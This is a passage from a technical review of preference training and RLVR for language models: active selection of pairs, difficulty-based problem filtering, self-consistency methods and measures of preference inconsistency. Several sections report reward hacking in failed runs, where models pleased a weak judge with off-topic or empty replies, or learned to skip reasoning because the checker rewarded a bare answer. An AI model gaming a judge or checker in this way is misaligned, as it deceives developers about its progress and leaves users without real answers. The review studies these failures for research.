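| Task, judge and model | Win rate: random | Win rate: APL | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 | +1.18 |
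| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini, Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.33 | +0.79 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 nano, Qwen2.5 7B | 53.4% | 49.1% | +0.31 | −0.04 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 mini, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1% | 51.6% | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |

Random selection won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. On instruction-following, the pairs that APL chose barely improved the 7-billion-parameter model, as we might expect if the model already ranked most of them correctly. In the harmlessness runs, APL did better than random selection on the benchmarks, but never by much more than 1 point.

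Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Several of APL's wins came in settings where some of the random runs had failed. For example, with DeBERTa as the judge of harmlessness, Llama averaged 73.7% with random selection and 96.5% with APL. The three random runs had a standard deviation of 38.7 points, which fits two runs at about 96% and one at about 29%.

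In failed runs, the model learned to score well with the judge without answering the prompt. One Llama model replied to a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election. The responses of a Gemma model trained with Beaver shrank from about 200 characters to none, yet its win rate rose above 70%. Benchmark accuracy, which reveals such failures when the win rate doesn't, fell by more than 9 points on average in six of the settings with random selection and three with APL.

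Oh and colleagues suggest that APL may make fragile training more stable. That fits their harmlessness results, where benchmark accuracy never fell that far with APL. But on instruction-following, it fell that far in three settings with APL and in three with random selection.

These failures may also affect ActiveDPO, because Lin, Verma and colleagues took the labels and scores for its question-answering task from the same DeBERTa reward model that Oh and colleagues used as their weak judge. ActiveDPO's runs selected only 50 pairs per round, so its models may not have had enough training to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but a higher DeBERTa score still isn't strong evidence of better answers.

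Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the strength of modern models. A model that learned most of what it needs in its original training may need only a change of style, which almost any sample of its own responses will teach. They don't test this explanation, which they could have done by repeating the comparison with a weaker starting model or with older responses. The selection rule itself is at least as plausible an explanation. Lin, Verma and colleagues tested a closely related rule, also based on large reward gaps, and found that it did worse than random selection on Llama 2 7B.

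The experiment also reports results only at the end of training. If both methods had learned most of what they could by then, a method that got there with half the labels would look no better than one that needed all of them. Oh and colleagues also note that they tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, and that they didn't cover code or long reasoning, where a model's uncertainty about its own answers offers another basis for selection.

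### When active selection is worth its cost

Active selection has beaten random selection when the rule targeted what the model had not yet learned and spread the labels over different prompts. It has failed when batches filled with variations on one prompt, and when the rule favoured pairs the model was already confident about. The best-supported successes also involve small reward models on fixed features, whose uncertainty is relatively easy to measure. None of these four studies tested BAL-PM's rule or Zhao and Jun's on a language model in training, so it isn't clear whether active selection is harder with language models or the rules tried on them were worse.

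The methods vary widely in how much computing they need. BAL-PM processes the pool with the language model once, which took a few hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and about four days for the larger ones. A full experiment then took about a day on a single A100 processor. For every label it requests, ActiveDPO has to generate 60 responses and compute a gradient for each. In Oh and colleagues' tests, a cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random selection.

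Whether the extra 172 seconds per cycle are expensive depends on who does the labelling. If an H200, the processor Oh and colleagues used, rents for 4 dollars an hour, that time costs about 19 cents. A label from a rater who earns 20 dollars an hour and spends two minutes on each comparison costs 67 cents, so a rule that saved one such label per cycle would pay for itself. If another language model provides labels for a fraction of a cent each, the rule would have to save dozens per cycle to break even.

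Active selection also takes more calendar time. A developer can send a random sample to raters all at once, but with BAL-PM must wait for labels in each of 75 rounds. Larger batches would reduce the waiting, but the developer would then select more pairs between updates to the model.

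## Does uncertainty in a model's reasoning show which examples to train on?

When a checker can mark the answers, models learn most from problems they solve some of the time, and uncertainty in their reasoning can help identify those problems. The evidence comes almost entirely from mathematics, and much of it is also consistent with a simpler rule of choosing problems by how often the model gets them right. It's unclear whether the same signals would identify good preference pairs, where there is no checker and people may reasonably disagree.

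### Three ways to measure it

Suppose a model answers the question from the savings example eight times. The question is how much a debt of 10,000 euros at 6% will grow to in seven years. Five of the answers are 15,036.30 euros, two are 14,200 euros because the model did not compound the interest, and one is 15,063.30 euros.

The simplest measure is disagreement among the final answers. Here the most common answer has a vote share of 5/8, or 63%. A low share shows that the model is unsure, but the model can still be wrong when the share is high. If it always forgot to compound, all eight answers would be 14,200.

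A second measure uses the probabilities of the tokens along the way. The entropy, or uncertainty, over the next token at step $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log_2 p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$. Perplexity, a close relative, summarises how improbable the model found the tokens it actually wrote:

$$U = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t)\Big)$$

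Perplexity is about 1.1 if every token has a probability of 0.9, and about 3.3 if every token has a probability of 0.3. Perplexity and entropy both pick up uncertainty that has nothing to do with the problem. For example, a model that gives similar probabilities to "so" and "therefore" has high entropy at that point, although the choice won't affect the answer.

The third measure is the least confident step, the token with the lowest $p_t(y_t)$ in the answer. Averages tend to hide it. In a 100-token answer where 99 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and one has 0.05, the perplexity is 1.08, compared with 1.05 if all 100 had 0.95.

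None of these needs an answer key. The success rate, which is the share of sampled answers that are right, does need one.

### Why middling problems give the most signal

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual training method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight, and each answer gets an advantage:

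$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size. (GRPO also limits the size of each update and usually penalises drift from a reference model.)

If four of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. If only one is right, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from that group.

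For a problem with success rate $p$, the chance that a group of eight answers includes both right and wrong ones is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. The table also gives the average sum of the advantages' absolute values, as a rough measure of how strongly a group updates the model.

| Success rate | Groups with both right and wrong answers | Average total push, relative to a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
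| 1% | 8% | 6% |
| 5% | 34% | 25% |
| 20% | 83% | 73% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 80% | 83% | 73% |
| 95% | 34% | 25% |

When a model solves a problem half the time, it is uncertain about the answer, but the checker can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Pairing any right answer with any wrong one therefore makes a clear comparison, so the case for using these problems is not a case for ambiguous examples. They resemble the pairs that Huang and colleagues' alignment potential metric selects, in which the preference is clear to the rater but the model has not yet learned it.

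### What problems that are too hard do to a model

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests the effect of difficulty on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. Before training, each model attempted every problem eight times. The researchers called a problem easy if all eight attempts were right and hard if all eight were wrong. They then used GRPO to train each model on each group separately. The table shows average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

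| Model | Before training | All problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 30.9 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.1 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B Instruct | 21.3 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 19.7 |

Medium problems did best with all three models, and hard ones did worst with the 7-billion-parameter models and the smaller Qwen model alike. (The paper's main text counts problems solved all eight times as medium too, while its appendix leaves them out.)

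Training on medium problems beat training on the full collection, but by too little to rely on. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so a single question changes the average by 0.67 points. Both Qwen models answered one more AIME question after training on medium problems than after training on everything. Without that question, the smaller model's advantage from medium problems would disappear. A safer conclusion is that developers can drop the unsolved problems without lowering scores.

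Training on hard problems mostly didn't help in these runs, but there was little sign of serious damage. The larger Qwen model ended 0.7 points below where it started, and the smaller one ended 1 point above. But in a second experiment, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on one problem at a time. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved its accuracy, while many hard ones lowered it sharply.

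In the worst case reported, the model was trained on a single geometry problem and got the right answer by writing just "40", without any working. The checker rewarded this, and the model learned to skip its reasoning. Over 58 training steps, its average answer on the benchmarks shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, fell from 65% to 48%. GRPO makes this kind of accident worse because it gives a large advantage to the only correct answer in a group of eight. Training on one problem exaggerates the effect, though, since other problems would normally dilute it.

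Some of the hard problems also have wrong answer keys. One asks for the total cost of a 14-day course of pills. The key lists 41 dollars, which is the cost for one day, so the checker rejects the correct answer of 574 dollars. A model that solves the problem correctly will be marked wrong every time, and the problem will look extremely hard. This is the same kind of error as in pair B of the savings example, where the label marks the wrong response as better, but here the problem has a checkable answer.

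The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates it into thousands of features. Training on medium problems strengthened features that respond to words for drawing and checking conclusions. Training on hard problems suppressed the largest number of reasoning features and often strengthened superficial ones, such as a feature for the letters that name points in geometry. This is consistent with the model learning shortcuts, but it doesn't show that these changes caused the drop in accuracy.

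### Occasional success is not always enough

A mixed group guarantees a signal, but the model may still learn little from it. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model answered it correctly at least once during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time afterward. Of the hard problems, 30% were unlearnable for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 22% for Llama 3.2 3B and 17% for Qwen2.5 3B.

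A shortage of right answers doesn't seem to explain the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems. The gap remained when Chen, He and Zhao sampled more answers and reused old successes so that every group of eight contained exactly one right answer. The gradients from right answers to the unlearnable problems had little in common with those from other problems, so progress on other problems didn't carry over. The reasoning behind these right answers was also often incoherent or wrong, which again suggests lucky guesses.

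"Unlearnable" is probably too strong. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that models do improve on these problems during training, at roughly a third of the rate for learnable ones. It also points out that difficulty labels are unreliable because they come from a limited number of sampled answers. Chen, He and Zhao used 32 answers per problem, which gives a problem with a true success rate of 12% a 45% chance of scoring below 10%. They reduced this noise by keeping only problems that got the same label in three separate training runs. Labels based on eight attempts are even noisier, because a model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 17% chance of failing all eight, and the problem is then labeled hard.

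Developers can also make a hard problem easier instead of dropping it. The researchers who studied difficulty on MATH reversed their hard problems, giving the model the answer and asking for one of the numbers in the original question. The savings question would become: "A debt at 6% a year grows to 15,036.30 euros in seven years. How large was it at the start?" Training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rewritten problems gave an average accuracy of 36.9%, compared with 31.9% for the originals. (The researchers' own comparison shows a slightly larger gain, because the scores it lists for the original hard problems are identical to those of the untrained model.) *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) also rewrites problems as simpler variants, and it adjusts the difficulty as the model improves.

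Some developers already filter training problems by success rate. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes selecting problems that are hard for the model but not out of reach, and removing the easiest ones as the model improves. It warns that checker errors matter more when the model solves nearly every problem. Many of the remaining "failures" may then be mistakes in the answer key.

### Matching uncertainty with correctness

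Success rates require answer keys, so it would be useful if the model's own uncertainty could replace them. In *Learn More with Less*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) first tested standard active selection methods by training Qwen2.5 0.5B with GRPO on 10% of MATH, repeating each run five times. A random 10% gave an accuracy of 31.0%, and the problems with the highest perplexity gave 30.8%. Three other methods, based on variety or on a language model's assessment of each problem, gave 30.4% to 31.1%. Training on all of MATH gave 33.2%.

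Their explanation is that perplexity ignores whether the answers are right. If the model gives the tokens of a right answer an average probability of 0.9, training can raise that probability only slightly. If the average is 0.3, training can raise it much more, and the gradients are large and erratic. Yi and colleagues measured larger gradients on problems where confidence and correctness didn't match.

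They therefore look for problems on which the model is confident when right and unsure when wrong, which they call uncertainty consistency. The measure is the correlation between perplexity and correctness over $K$ sampled answers:

$$r = \frac{\bar{U}_1 - \bar{U}_0}{s}\sqrt{\frac{K_1 K_0}{K^2}}$$

$\bar{U}_1$ is the average perplexity of the $K_1$ right answers, $\bar{U}_0$ is the average perplexity of the $K_0$ wrong answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of perplexity over all the answers. If four right answers each have a perplexity of 1.2 and four wrong answers each have 1.8, $r$ is −1, the best possible score. If the two perplexities are swapped, $r$ is +1.

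This version needs many samples, so Yi and colleagues use it to select problems before training. For selection during training, they use a second score:

$$r_{\text{online}} = \frac{1}{K}\Big(\sum_{A_i > 0} \frac{A_i}{U_i} + \gamma \sum_{A_i < 0} \frac{A_i}{U_i}\Big)$$

A problem's score rises when the model gives correct answers confidently and falls when it gives wrong answers confidently. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much the wrong answers count. In each batch, the model trains on the 30% of problems with the highest scores.

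The table gives accuracy on MATH after training on 30% of the problems, in per cent.

| Model | All problems | Before training: random | Perplexity | Consistency | During training: random | Perplexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.2 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 72.1 | 68.2 | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.8 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 63.3 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 52.0 | 50.9 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 52.5 |

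Training on 30% of the problems, selected by consistency during training, matched the accuracy of training on the full collection. With 10%, the largest Qwen model's accuracy was 1.8 points lower than with the full collection, and using 50% did not clearly improve on 30%. Choosing the 30% of problems with the lowest success rates did worse than random selection for all three models, by 0.5 to 4.4 points.

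Plain perplexity failed when the researchers selected problems in advance. But when they selected problems during training, it beat random selection by 1 to 4 points and came within 1.5 points of the new measure. With Llama on GSM8K's school-level problems, it beat the new measure, 90.5% to 89.9%. The standard approach may therefore have failed mainly because scores from the starting model go out of date as the model trains.

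The new measure may also work largely because it selects problems of middling difficulty. It performed best with a small $\gamma$, such as 0.1. If all answers to a problem have the same perplexity $U$, the score simplifies to

$$(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{U}$$

where $p$ is the share of right answers in the group. This is highest when half the answers are right, and 0 when all or none are. Yi and colleagues don't compare their measure with simply picking the problems whose success rate is closest to 50%, which would show whether perplexity adds anything.

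The paper presents the method as a way to reduce the work of writing answer keys, but both versions check answers to every candidate problem, so the keys must already exist. The version used before training doesn't save computing either. It samples 64 answers to each of 7,500 problems, for a total of 480,000. A full training run needs only 102,400, from 50 steps with 256 problems per step and eight answers per problem. The version used during training still generates every answer in the training run and avoids only the updates on the problems it skips.

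### Preferring the answers a model agrees on

Preference training can use agreement among a model's answers, instead of an answer key, as a sign of correctness. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sample eight answers to each problem, then pair a chosen response that gives the most common final answer with a rejected response that gives the least common one. They drop problems where the most common answer gets less than half of the votes, and they raise this threshold in the second round.

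The loss for each pair is a DPO loss plus an SFT term on the chosen response, both multiplied by the difference in vote share. In the savings example, the pair would be the answer with five votes (15,036.30) and the answer with one vote (15,063.30), so its weight would be $(5-1)/8 = 0.5$.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after two rounds, in per cent, when it answers each test problem once.

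| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Pairs ranked by a reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| SFT on the most common answers | 56.7 | 17.0 |
| Pairs built from agreement | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| Pairs built from the answer key | 64.3 | 20.3 |

Training based on agreement among the model's answers worked almost as well as training with the answer key. On GSM8K, SFT on the most common answers achieved about two-thirds of the 22.7-point gain without comparing better and worse answers. The starting model also had no instruction training, so part of the gain may come from learning to set out an answer properly.

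This method favours the pairs a model is most sure of, the opposite of what active selection does. Prasad and colleagues tested how sure the model should be by varying the vote threshold on MATH for one round of training:

| Minimum vote share | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 6,700 | 2,400 | 1,800 | 700 |
| Chosen responses more often right than rejected ones, in points | 18 | 44 | 57 | 68 |
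| Accuracy after training | 15.4% | 16.3% | 17.4% | 14.8% |

Stricter thresholds gave cleaner labels until too few pairs remained. Weighting the pairs by vote margin also added 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH in the first round. For this method, uncertainty is mainly useful for identifying unreliable labels.

Preferring the most common answer works because vote share and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.8 in these tasks. Vote share no longer indicates accuracy when the model makes the same mistake consistently. If the model failed to compound the interest in six of eight answers, 14,200 would become the chosen answer, and training would make the mistake more common.

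### Branching where confidence is lowest

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization*, use uncertainty to decide where in an answer to make a comparison. In a small pilot study of wrong answers, they found that the first error came after the least confident token in about 75% of cases. (With two positions picked at random, it would be about 50%.) Their method, CGPO, builds a pair in four steps:

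1. The model answers a problem once, and CGPO finds the token with the lowest probability.
2. It keeps the text before that token and takes the eight most likely tokens that could come next.
3. A reward model scores the eight. The best one starts the chosen continuation and the worst one starts the rejected continuation.
4. The model continues from each until its confidence drops very low again or the answer ends.

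DPO then trains the model on the two continuations. Across seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 83.7% to 85.8% on GSM8K and from 57.3% to 58.5% on MATH. Step-DPO, an earlier method that branches at the first error and needs stronger models or people to find it, gained 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH with the same number of pairs.

It isn't clear that branching at low-confidence tokens explains CGPO's advantage. In one test, Lu and colleagues moved the branching point in the Step-DPO data to the token where the model was least confident. On two models, accuracy on both benchmarks stayed the same or fell by up to 0.4 points. The advantage may therefore come from training on text that the model wrote itself, or from the reward model.

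They conclude that CGPO doesn't depend on a strong reward model, but in their results the reward model matters a lot. Without one, when the two continuations began with the most and least likely of the eight tokens, MetaMath-Llama 8B gained 2.0 points on GSM8K instead of 4.6, and 0.2 on MATH instead of 1.4. Branching at a random token with the same reward model would be the most direct test of whether low confidence matters.

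The gains from agreement and from branching aren't comparable, because Prasad and colleagues started with a model that solved 41% of GSM8K, while most of Lu and colleagues' models already solved over 80%. The two methods could be combined with others, such as *CAT* (2026), which gives more weight to pairs whose rejected answer is wrong and confident.

### What may not carry over to preferences

Most preference data has no checker, so a success rate isn't available. Developers can use a reward model's scores in GRPO instead. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group of equally good answers has no effect on training, but continuous scores almost always differ a little, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference. If four answers score 7.00 and four score 7.02, the gap is probably noise, yet their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as if four answers to a math problem were wrong and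 four were right.

Agreement among a model's answers also means something different when no answer is correct. If five of eight answers to pair D favor clearing the debt and three favor investing, self-consistency training would treat clearing the debt as right and investing as wrong, with a weight of 0.25. Prasad and colleagues found that models became more consistent with each round of training. In mathematics, that mostly meant more correct answers, but here it would turn a slight preference into a strong one, regardless of what people think. They leave tasks without a single final answer to future work.

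Branching has a similar problem. The least confident token in an answer to pair D could well be "clear" or "invest", since that word commits the answer to one option. CGPO would then use a reward model to choose one option, and would train the language model to avoid the other.

A model's confidence also doesn't show that people agree. A model might recommend clearing the debt eight times out of eight even if raters split evenly. Yi and colleagues check uncertainty against an outside standard, which could in principle work here using the raters' votes instead of the answer key, but that again takes several labels per prompt.

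## How is inconsistency in a model's preferences measured?

A model can choose with high confidence in every comparison and still make contradictory choices. Some tests check whether its choices among several options are consistent with one another. Others check whether a choice stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the two options or rewording the question. Language models answer partly at random, so all of these tests also pick up some contradictions that occur by chance, and the number depends on how strongly the model favors one option over another.

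### Cycles that appear by chance

The simplest test is to count preference cycles. The model compares every pair in a triple of responses, and the triple forms a cycle if the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse of all three. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. The cycle rate is the share of triples that form a cycle.

Suppose that a model does have a ranking, with A first and C last, and that each comparison follows it with probability $p$. The first loop needs two comparisons that follow the ranking and one that doesn't. The reverse loop needs one that follows it and two that don't. The chance of a cycle is therefore

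$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

At 60%, cycles appear 24% of the time, almost the same as the 25% for coin flips. At 90%, they appear 9% of the time. If training made a model more decisive in this way, its cycle rate would fall by more than half even though its ranking stayed the same.

The usual test for option order also picks up random variation. A researcher asks the model about a pair once with A first and once with B first, and counts how often the answer changes. But a model with no preference for either position would still change its answer with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability of choosing A.

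| Comparisons that follow the ranking | Triples that form a cycle by chance | Pairs whose answer changes by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 24% | 48% |
| 75% | 19% | 38% |
| 90% | 9% | 18% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |

It is better to ask many times in each order and compare the probabilities:

$$\text{order effect} = P(\text{A chosen} \mid \text{A first}) - P(\text{A chosen} \mid \text{A second})$$

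A model without position bias scores about 0 on this measure, no matter how indecisive it is. A model that picks the first option 70% of the time, regardless of the option's content, scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

A judge can pass these tests and still be a poor one. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response produces no cycles and never changes its answer when the order of the responses is swapped.

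### Strong stochastic transitivity

Repeated questions also allow a better test of whether choices fit together. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that the model prefers A to B. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that

$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}) \quad \text{whenever } p_{AB} \text{ and } p_{BC} \text{ are at least } \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. If A beats C only 65% of the time, the deficit is 0.15. This measure doesn't penalize a model for cycles that arise by chance, since a model that picks the higher-ranked option 60% of the time for every pair meets the requirement exactly.

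The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies this condition, because the reward difference between A and C is the sum of the two smaller differences. Any model that gives each option a fixed score and adds the same kind of independent noise to every score also satisfies it. A real violation therefore means that the preferences don't come from a single ranking with this kind of noise.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a sensible rater can violate the requirement. In the savings example, let A be the advice to clear the debt, B the same advice with a spelling mistake, and C the advice to invest. A rater might prefer A to B 95% of the time, B to C 52% of the time and A to C 55% of the time. The majority preferences all fit the ranking A, B, C, yet the deficit is 0.40. The noise here isn't independent, because A and B both lose appeal when the rater feels more relaxed about debt.

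### One noisy ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used this requirement to look for inconsistency that noise can't explain. They tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks, each with 50 items. In two tasks, which had right answers, the models picked the US city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. In the other two, they picked the funnier joke or decided which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task several times, with four versions of the prompt and the options in both orders.

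The test works as follows:

1. Score each item by its average win rate against all the others.
2. Fit a curve that turns the gap between two items' scores into a win probability. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls when the gap widens.
3. Simulate 1,000 datasets from this curve, with as many comparisons as the real one.
4. Compare the average deficit in the real data with the average deficit in the simulated data.

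The simulated models have one ranking, so their deficits come only from chance. Anything beyond that is structured inconsistency. (The method is approximate, since it uses win rates as a stand-in for the hidden scores.)

Chawla and colleagues ran the test separately for each combination of prompt and option order, so that neither could cause the violations. All 27 model-task combinations they list had larger deficits than chance would produce, but the size of the excess varied widely. The median excess was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically detectable but negligible, and 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B was in between, with 1.1 to 3.3 points depending on the task.

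The paper claims that its results also hold when it controls for the labels on the options, but this is doubtful. The experiment names the two options with random letters so that a model can't favour "option 1". According to the published procedure, it draws the letters once for each pair and uses them in every comparison of that pair. If a model prefers the letter K to Q, the item named K gets an advantage that repeating the comparison doesn't remove. The advantage also differs from pair to pair, which is the kind of irregularity that the test detects. The paper describes a check for this but doesn't report running it.

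They attribute the inconsistency to a model holding several rankings, each consistent in itself. Such rankings can combine into a cycle, which is an old observation about voting. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A then beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two.

To test this, they fitted a mixture of up to five rankings:

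$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \Big[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how often the model uses ranking $k$, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that ranking, and $\alpha_k$ is the share of choices made by coin flip. The effective number of rankings is $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k)$, which is 1 if the model always uses the same ranking and 2 if it uses two rankings equally often.

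The effective number was clearly above 1 in 19 of 28 combinations and reached 4.9. The mixture often predicted the results for held-out pairs better than a single ranking did, mainly on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. In the mixture fitted to human answers to the moral dilemmas, the largest group of choices (59%) protected children and pregnant women, and another 26% protected people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the larger group's.

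The mixture can't fully explain the structured inconsistency. In the other nine combinations, the mixture needed only about one ranking, yet most of these also had structured inconsistency. On the half-lives, for example, Gemma 3 12B had an excess deficit of 4.1 points but 1.00 effective rankings. Conversely, OLMo 3 7B had 4.9 effective rankings on city populations, a task where the mixture generally improved predictions little or not at all.

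The extra rankings may also come partly from the prompts. The first test kept prompts and orders separate, but the mixture was fitted to all the answers together. For the jokes, two of the four prompts gave the model the role of a professional comedian. If the model ranked jokes differently in that role, the mixture could include a second ranking even though the model was consistent under each prompt. Fitting the mixture to one prompt at a time would show whether this happened.

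A model may have several rankings because it is inconsistent about a fact or because its values conflict, and the number of rankings does not distinguish the two. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, places Denver 41st among cities by size in its main ranking but third in two others, which have a combined weight of 41%. (Denver is actually 19th.) This inconsistency is about a fact, as it might be with pair C in the savings example, whereas several rankings on pair D could reflect a real conflict of values.

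### A direct test of moral rankings

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any mixture of rankings could explain models' moral choices. The study used GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning switched off. In each trial, a model read short descriptions of two wrongs and picked the worse one. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being.

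Seven principles make 21 pairs, and a complete set of choices covers all of them. Wasson and colleagues tested each model on 12 sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders, for a total of 60 sets across five models. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the model, so the results contain no sampling noise. They applied three standards to each set.

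| Standard | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, held weakly | Every pair follows the ranking with a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| One ranking, held firmly | Every pair follows it with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| A mixture of rankings | The probabilities are a weighted average of rankings | 13 of 60 (22%) |

For three options, the last standard requires that $p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1$ for every ordering of the three. Seven options need more conditions, so the researchers listed all 5,040 possible rankings and used a program to search for weights on these rankings that reproduced the model's probabilities.

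The 60% is better than it looks, because only 0.24% of all possible patterns of 21 choices fit a ranking, so a model that chose at random would almost never pass. The standard is also strict. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with a probability of only 51% each fails, just like one that is certain of all three. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6.

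The 22% figure is evidence against the idea that models hold several coherent rankings. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fit would always pass the third standard, so it can't reproduce the choices in the other 47 sets, however many rankings it contains. The two studies used different models and questions, and some of the models in the first study reason before they answer. Still, this is the most direct evidence that much of the inconsistency has another cause.

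Averaging can hide this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed the first and third standards. Gemini hadn't passed the third in any single set. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Averaging conflicting answers moves the probabilities towards 50%, where the third standard is easy to pass. Even a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 60%, passes, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 is only 0.8. Indecision therefore raises a model's cycle rate but also makes the model more likely to pass as a mixture of rankings.

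Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. Some of these changes may be small, since the count includes cases where two neighbouring principles switched places. Others are large. For example, in one set, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and as the second-least bad in the other. In 8 of the 30 cases, the model's choices fitted a single ranking in one order but not in the other.

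### Rewording the question

The earlier paper *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion. It used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and compared a model's answers across paraphrases of a question, related questions on a topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations.

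Their measure builds on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers under two wordings, and $M$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

$$D(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

For more than two wordings, they find the distribution closest to all of them and take the average distance from it. A score of 0 means that the wording made no difference. The maximum is about 0.46 when the choice is between supporting and opposing something. (That figure matches the square root of the divergence, in natural logarithms, rather than the divergence itself.)

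Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so. Across related questions on a topic, Llama 3 70B had an average inconsistency of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the human participants. Its inconsistency ranged from 0 on women's rights to about 0.4 on euthanasia, and it was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. Base models were generally more consistent than fine-tuned ones.

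The comparison with people favours the models, because Moore and colleagues used probabilities for the models but single answers for the people. A model that supports euthanasia with a probability of 60% under every wording scores 0 for inconsistency. A person with the same leaning who decided afresh each time would give different answers to two wordings 48% of the time, and would get the maximum score each time that happened. A model that stays close to 50:50 under every wording also gets a low score, which might explain part of the base models' advantage.

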